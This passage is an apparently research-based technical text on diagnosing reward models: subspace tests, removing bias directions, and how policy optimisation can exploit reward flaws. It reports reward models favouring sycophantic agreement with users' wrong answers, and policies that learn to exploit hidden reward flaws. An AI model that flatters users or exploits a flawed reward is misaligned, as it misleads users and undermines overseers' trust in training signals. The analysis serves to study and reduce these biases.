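which is zero if nothing outside the subspace matters. When the analyst has kept only accuracy and the features are independent, this gives 67%, exactly the share that the refitted function could not explain. In the case of the wrongly kept politeness, replacing each response's accuracy with another response's gives 33%, although the refit left only 3% unexplained. The second test therefore catches a mistake that the first one almost misses.

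With hidden states, one can combine the part inside the subspace from one response with the part outside it from another, which is better than adding random noise. The earlier reward had the term 5(x₄ − x₅), which is zero for all real text because the two features are always equal. Adding independent standard normal noise to both features would move the score by about 7 points, but swapping parts between real responses keeps x₄ and x₅ equal.

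But if the parts inside and outside the subspace are related, swapping can produce states that no text would produce. A large change in score could then mean that a direction is missing, or only that the network behaves oddly on such states. To tell these apart, the analyst can look for pairs of real responses with nearly the same W'x and compare their scores, or rewrite responses to change an attribute that isn't on the list, as RATE does.

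### Comparing subspaces across samples and models

A recovered subspace should also be roughly the same when the analysis uses different data. If the columns of U and V are orthonormal bases of two estimated subspaces, the singular values of U'V are the cosines of the principal angles between the subspaces. When all the angles are zero, the subspaces are identical, even if their bases differ. In the running example, the rotated axes (u, v) are each 45 degrees from the corresponding original axes (x₁, x₂), but both pairs span the same plane, so both principal angles are zero.

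An analyst can split the data in half, run the analysis on each half and keep three directions from each. In the running example, two of the angles between the two sets of directions will be small. The third will typically be about 75 degrees, because it is the angle between two arbitrary directions among the eight irrelevant features. One large angle suggests that the analyst has kept one direction too many. A real but weak direction can also produce a large angle in a small sample, but that angle shrinks as the sample grows. Separate halves are safer than overlapping resamples, which can make noise look stable because they share some of the same accidental patterns.

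Some overlap occurs by chance. For two random k-dimensional subspaces of a d-dimensional space, the squared cosines average k/d. This average is 0.002 for ten directions in a hidden state with 4,096 coordinates, but 0.53 for ten directions among 19 attributes.

Small angles don't show that the recovered structure is correct, because a method can make the same mistake on every sample, as linear regression does with length.

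Comparing reward models trained from different random seeds shows whether a direction comes from the training data or from one training run. The coordinates of separate models' hidden states don't correspond, so one can compute W'x for each of two models on the same responses and find the canonical correlations between the two sets of values.

Reward models with similar training can differ a lot. Fein and colleagues tested three Skywork reward models that share a training procedure but started from different language models. For questions that each model answered correctly by itself, a simulated user suggested a wrong answer. The models favoured that answer 24%, 31% and 43% of the time.

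### Repeating the tests on new prompts

Directions estimated on one kind of prompt may not describe the reward on another. Fein and colleagues estimated a length direction from school mathematics problems by subtracting the average final hidden state of concise correct answers from that of verbose ones. They then removed this direction from the hidden states of responses to the more varied prompts in RewardBench 2. In an older model based on DeBERTa, a small language model, this reduced the rank correlation between score and length from 0.61 to 0.07, so the direction transferred well.

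The result for newer models is harder to interpret. AllenAI's 8-billion-parameter reward model penalised wordy answers to the mathematics problems, but its scores already rose with length on RewardBench 2. Removing the direction increased the correlation between score and length from 0.37 to 0.44. Fein and colleagues interpret this as correcting an excessive penalty on length. That would be right if the model also undervalued long answers to the RewardBench 2 prompts, but the correlation alone can't establish that.

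The test should also compare responses to the same prompt, because scores include an arbitrary constant for each prompt. When Fein and colleagues pooled all their AlpacaEval prompts (open-ended instructions), an earlier correction method cut the correlation between length and score from 0.32 to 0.04. Among responses to the same prompt, however, the average correlation was 0.12 with that method and 0.10 without any correction. Correcting with a length direction estimated from separate AlpacaEval prompts reduced the within-prompt correlation to 0.04.

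### Rewards whose structure is known

An analyst can also run the analysis on a reward they wrote themselves and check whether it recovers the features that reward uses. Bewley, Lawry and Richards (2023), in *Learning Interpretable Models of Aircraft Handling Behaviour*, did this for simulated jets. They described each moment of a flight with 30 features and wrote three reward functions, which used 3, 4 and 13 of them. Artificial raters used these functions to compare pairs of flights. From 1,000 comparisons per task, Bewley and colleagues learned both neural reward models and reward trees, which assign a score by applying a series of threshold rules to single features.

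In one task, the pilot had to chase another jet. The true reward was highest at a distance of 20 from the other jet, fell as aiming error and roll increased, and included a large penalty for flying below an altitude of 50. The best of ten learned trees used all four true features and recovered the altitude limit. But it also used features that were not in the true reward, such as closing speed, and it did not recover the ideal distance, since the smallest distance in any of its rules was 43.3.

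An autopilot trained on this tree nevertheless earned slightly more of the true reward than one trained on the true reward. Good behaviour therefore did not show that the tree had recovered the right structure. Bewley and colleagues suggest that the comparisons may have contained too little information about the ideal distance, and the extra features may have made the reward easier to learn from.

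For language reward models, a more informative test would keep real inputs and invent only the reward. An analyst could take the hidden states h of real responses, choose directions a and b, define a reward of a'h − (b'h)², and see whether each method finds a and b. If inverse regression works on Gaussian inputs but fails here, that would show that real text violates its conditions. The analyst could also shuffle the scores, in which case the method should find nothing. Neither test shows that the real reward is as simple as the invented one.

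### Biases that one direction removes

Fein and colleagues applied their method of removing directions to several biases in five reward models. If p is the direction, scaled to length 1, and w the weights of a linear head, the score becomes

r_new = w'h − (w'p)(p'h).

The method subtracts a multiple of the response's value along p, which is the same as replacing w with its component perpendicular to p.

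The table shows three biases before and after removal, in percentage points. The length gap is the model's accuracy when the correct answer is verbose minus its accuracy when the correct answer is concise. The uncertainty penalty is the accuracy lost when the correct answer opens with a hedge. Position spread is the standard deviation of accuracy as the correct option moves from A to D, averaged over four datasets.

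| Reward model | Length gap | Uncertainty penalty | Position spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 34.2 → 0.8 | 9.4 → −3.6 | 22.3 → 6.4 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | −11.8 → −3.0 | 30.6 → −1.5 | 9.8 → 9.5 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | −13.9 → −3.1 | 23.1 → 1.8 | 5.4 → 4.4 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −25.0 → −6.4 | 22.6 → 0.5 | 8.3 → 6.9 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | −7.5 → −5.5 | 27.1 → 0.8 | 4.5 → 4.6 |

The method nearly eliminated the uncertainty penalty and greatly reduced most of the length gaps, but it substantially reduced position bias only in DeBERTa. Reducing a bias doesn't necessarily improve a model. DeBERTa originally picked verbose correct answers 84% of the time. After its length bias was removed, its accuracy was about 46% whether or not the correct answer was verbose. That is slightly worse than guessing, so nearly all of its apparent skill had come from length.

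Part of this success follows from the algebra. Because p is the difference between two group averages, removing it makes the two groups' average scores exactly equal on the examples used to compute p. The experiment tests whether this effect carries over to other examples and whether the model stays accurate. Mean accuracy on RewardBench 2 was 70.1% before any removal and at least 69.3% after each one.

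The results for sycophancy were worse. Here p separates answers that agree with the user's suggestion from answers that disagree. Averaged over models and datasets, removing p lowered agreement with wrong suggestions from 44% to 38% on questions the model could answer by itself. It lowered agreement with correct suggestions from 51% to 27% on questions the model had got wrong.

Fein and colleagues also class sensitivity to model style as resistant to linear correction. They correlated the reward for each response with its probability under a given language model, relative to other language models. The correlations averaged about 0.1 in absolute value and reached 0.37. All five reward models tended to score text higher when Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct assigned it a relatively high probability. This might reflect style, but such responses may also be better. They don't report how removing a direction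 for this bias would change the rewards.

### Nonlinear structure or poor probes?

In a reward model with a linear head, the score, including any sycophantic part, is a linear function of the final hidden state. But the attribute the analyst wants to isolate may be a nonlinear function of that state. For example, "agrees with a wrong claim" is the product of agreement and wrongness. If the state represents each of these along its own direction but doesn't represent their product, no linear probe can isolate agreement with wrong claims.

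The drop in helpful agreement isn't strong evidence of such entanglement. When a reward model can't identify the correct answer, it can still favour a correct suggestion just because the user made it. Perfectly removing the effect of agreement would remove this benefit too. It is more puzzling that the models still accepted 38% of wrong suggestions. The user's claim may affect the score along other directions, or removing p may have destroyed information the models needed to recognise correct answers. Testing the altered models on questions without suggestions would help distinguish these explanations.

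The amount removed also matters. In a separate experiment, Fein and colleagues tried to make models favour statements of high confidence only when the answer was correct. In AllenAI's model, fully removing the confidence directions lowered the correlation between preferred confidence and correctness from 0.27 to 0.10, but removing half of each component raised it to 0.33. They tested sycophancy only with full removal.

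To look for nonlinear structure more directly, they trained linear classifiers on the hidden states, removed one direction and trained again. The table gives the range of AUC over the five models, where 0.5 is guessing:

| Classifier's task | Before removal | After removal |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.84–1.00 | 0.51–0.77 |
| Uncertainty | 0.81–1.00 | 0.52–0.56 |
| Position | 0.64–0.94 | 0.51–0.54 |
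| Model style | 0.66–0.85 | 0.53–0.62 |
| Agreeing with wrong or correct claims | 0.49–0.77 | 0.38–0.53 |

Fein and colleagues read this as support for their division into simple and complex biases. Uncertainty fits this division well, since one direction contains nearly all the linear information. But style looks much like position, which they call simple. For sycophancy, a low AUC could result from nonlinear structure, missing information, or too few labelled examples for thousands of coordinates. AUCs well below 0.5 suggest these estimates are unreliable.

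A nonlinear classifier trained on the same states would be a better test. If it did much better than the linear one on new questions, the states would contain the information in nonlinear form. If both improved steadily with more labels, the original probe was poor. If neither improved, the final state may not contain the distinction, and earlier layers would be the next place to look. For now, the evidence shows that one particular linear correction doesn't fix sycophancy, which is useful to developers but doesn't show how the network represents sycophancy.

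### Which directions a network can learn

The tests above can detect only structure that the reward model learned, so all of them could label a direction irrelevant even though it matters to raters. Higuchi, Kawata and colleagues (2026), in *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization*, analyse when a small network finds the direction its reward depends on. They assume standard normal inputs and scores y = f(θ'x) + noise, where θ is the hidden direction and the link function f is a polynomial with an upper limit. The network has one hidden layer. Training starts each neuron with a random direction and updates that direction after every new example.

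At the start, a neuron's direction has a cosine with θ of only about 1/√d, or 0.016 with 4,096 inputs. How quickly it improves depends on the Hermite polynomials,

He₁ = t, He₂ = t² − 1, He₃ = t³ − 3t, He₄ = t⁴ − 6t² + 3, …

which are uncorrelated with one another when t is standard normal. The information exponent of f is the lowest degree i, from 1 upwards, for which E[f(t)Heᵢ(t)] is not zero. A term of degree i gives the neuron a signal proportional to the cosine raised to the power i − 1. With a cosine of 0.016, a degree of 4 makes the signal roughly 4,000 times weaker than a degree of 2 does.

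Transforming the scores before learning from them can lower the information exponent. *Computational-Statistical Gaps in Gaussian Single-Index Models* (2024) shows that the generative exponent is the smallest information exponent that any transformation of the output can achieve.

If t is length, f(t) = −He₄(t) = −t⁴ + 6t² − 3 describes a rater who likes fairly short or fairly long answers, with peaks at t = ±1.73, but dislikes lengths in between and at the extremes. Its information exponent is 4. No transformation of the scores can lower the exponent to 1, because f is symmetric and so is any function of f. But squaring the scores gives E[f(t)²He₂(t)] = 192, so the generative exponent is 2.

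Inverse regression uses the same fact, because slicing the scores is a way of transforming them. Sliced inverse regression relies on a degree-1 signal, so it misses this direction, but SAVE can find it through a degree-2 signal.

### How weighting by reward helps

Higuchi and colleagues train the network on examples weighted by exp(y/β), where β is a temperature. This imitates training on responses from a policy that already favours high rewards. The neuron then learns from

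y·exp(y/β) = y + y²/β + y³/(2β²) + …

instead of from y alone. The y² term supplies the squared scores, so weighting gives −He₄ a signal of degree 2 and of size about 192/β when β is large.

They prove that a constant fraction of the neurons then reach a substantial cosine with θ after about

β^(2(I−1)) · d^max(p−1, 1)

examples, ignoring constants and logarithms. Here p is the generative exponent and I is the lowest power of f that achieves it. For −He₄ both are 2, so the time is about β²d. Getting within ε of a cosine of 1 then takes about β²d/ε² more. Without weighting, the relevant degree would be 4 and the growth in d would be cubic:

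| Inputs, d | Growth with weighting, d | Growth without weighting, d³ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 1,536 | 1,536 | 3.6 billion |
| 4,096 | 4,096 | 69 billion |

These are growth rates, not numbers of examples, but they differ enough that an unweighted network might never find the direction in practice.

A very high temperature β makes the weights almost equal, which removes this advantage. The proof also requires β to exceed a constant that doesn't depend on d. Higuchi and colleagues interpret this requirement as a warning against concentrating too early on a few high-scoring examples. Their interpretation is plausible, but the constant comes from an approximation for large β, so the proof doesn't show that lower temperatures fail.

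The theorem's assumptions are far from the conditions of a language reward model. Real hidden states are not Gaussian, and a reward that depends on several directions may behave differently. Reward models also usually learn from choices, not noisy scores. Transforming a two-way choice can't reveal more than the choice itself, because every function of a two-valued label is linear in it. The Bradley–Terry formula applies a nonlinear function to the scores before the rater chooses, which may have a similar effect to transforming noisy scores, but the theorem doesn't cover this case.

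The restriction to polynomials matters too, because other functions can lack a degree-2 signal. A polynomial always has one, since its most extreme scores come only from large values of |t| and therefore have a high average t². *Can Neural Networks Achieve Optimal Computational-statistical Tradeoff?* (2026) gives the counterexample t²exp(−t²), which has a generative exponent of 4. Each score below the maximum comes from one value of |t| below 1 and one above 1, and these balance so that t² averages exactly 1 at every score. Sliced inverse regression and SAVE therefore both miss the direction, although changing t while holding everything else fixed would reveal it. According to *A Noise Sensitivity Exponent Controls Large Statistical-to-Computational Gaps* (2026), exponents above 2 occur only in extremely fine-tuned models, so this problem is probably rare.

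### How optimising a policy changes the structure

A recovered structure that passes every test on current responses may not describe the responses a language model produces after training against the reward. This training often penalises the model for moving away from its starting point. The optimal policy then gives each response its original probability multiplied by exp(r/β) and rescaled, where r is the reward and β is the strength of the penalty.

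In the running example with β = 1, this multiplies the density of length, which is proportional to exp(−x₂²/2), by exp(−x₂²). The product is proportional to exp(−3x₂²/2), a normal distribution with variance 1/3. Accuracy keeps its variance of 1, but its mean rises from 0 to 1. The average squared slope along length falls from 4 to 4/3, and the variance that length contributes to the reward falls from 2 to 2/9:

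| | Before training | β = 1 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance of length | 1 | 0.33 | 0.05 |
| Length's share of the gradient matrix | 80% | 57% | 16% |
| Length's Sobol index | 67% | 18% | 0.5% |
| Mean accuracy | 0 | 1 | 10 |

The reward function and its relevant subspace are the same in every column. But the last policy has learned to get length right, so an analyst who saw only its responses would wrongly conclude that length hardly matters. Average accuracy in that policy's column is also ten standard deviations above its starting value, so the analyst would have no earlier data on how the reward behaves at that level.

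A feature that barely affects the reward on the original responses can also become important after weighting by exp(r). Suppose the reward model has a flaw that adds 6 points for every unit of politeness above 3. Only 0.13% of the original responses are that polite, so a sample of 500 has a 51% chance of containing none, and then no test on that sample could detect the flaw. After weighting, responses above 3 make up half of the total weight, and their average politeness is about 6.

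The size of the rewards matters here as well as their order. Dividing every score by 4 has the same effect on the policy as multiplying β by 4. In the running example, this would leave length with a variance of 0.67 instead of 0.33. When Fein and colleagues removed the uncertainty direction from one Skywork model, the average gap between preferred and rejected responses shrank from 20.2 to 5.2, while accuracy on RewardBench 2 changed by only 0.1 points. A policy trained on the new scores with the same β would change much less.

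Low temperatures also magnify errors in the recovered direction. Higuchi and colleagues bound the true reward the policy loses to these errors. For a link with rounded peaks like those of −He₄, this part of the bound grows about 3.4-fold each time the temperature halves, not counting a separate factor for how well the training data cover the new policy's responses. The bound can grow faster if the weights come from an imperfect reward model instead of observed scores.

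Lamparth and colleagues prove a more general limit on testing with a fixed set of responses. Removing a bias, replacing it with another and overcorrecting it can all produce identical scores on such a set, even if the evaluator knows the true reward. These tests therefore can't guarantee what happens after training, though this doesn't mean that they always mislead. None of the 30 published works on reducing biases that Lamparth and colleagues examined reported enough evidence to rule out both replacement and overcorrection.

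They recommend optimising against the corrected reward from at least two starting policies, either by training or by picking the highest-scoring of many responses, and then measuring changes in length, confidence, sycophancy and correctness. The same responses can be used to repeat the refit and the test outside the subspace. If a function of W'x explained 95% of the variance before training but only 60% afterwards, the policy may have found a direction that the original sample didn't reveal. The analyst should also check the absolute error, because optimisation reduces the variance along directions the policy has already got right, so the same small error becomes a larger share of the remaining variance.
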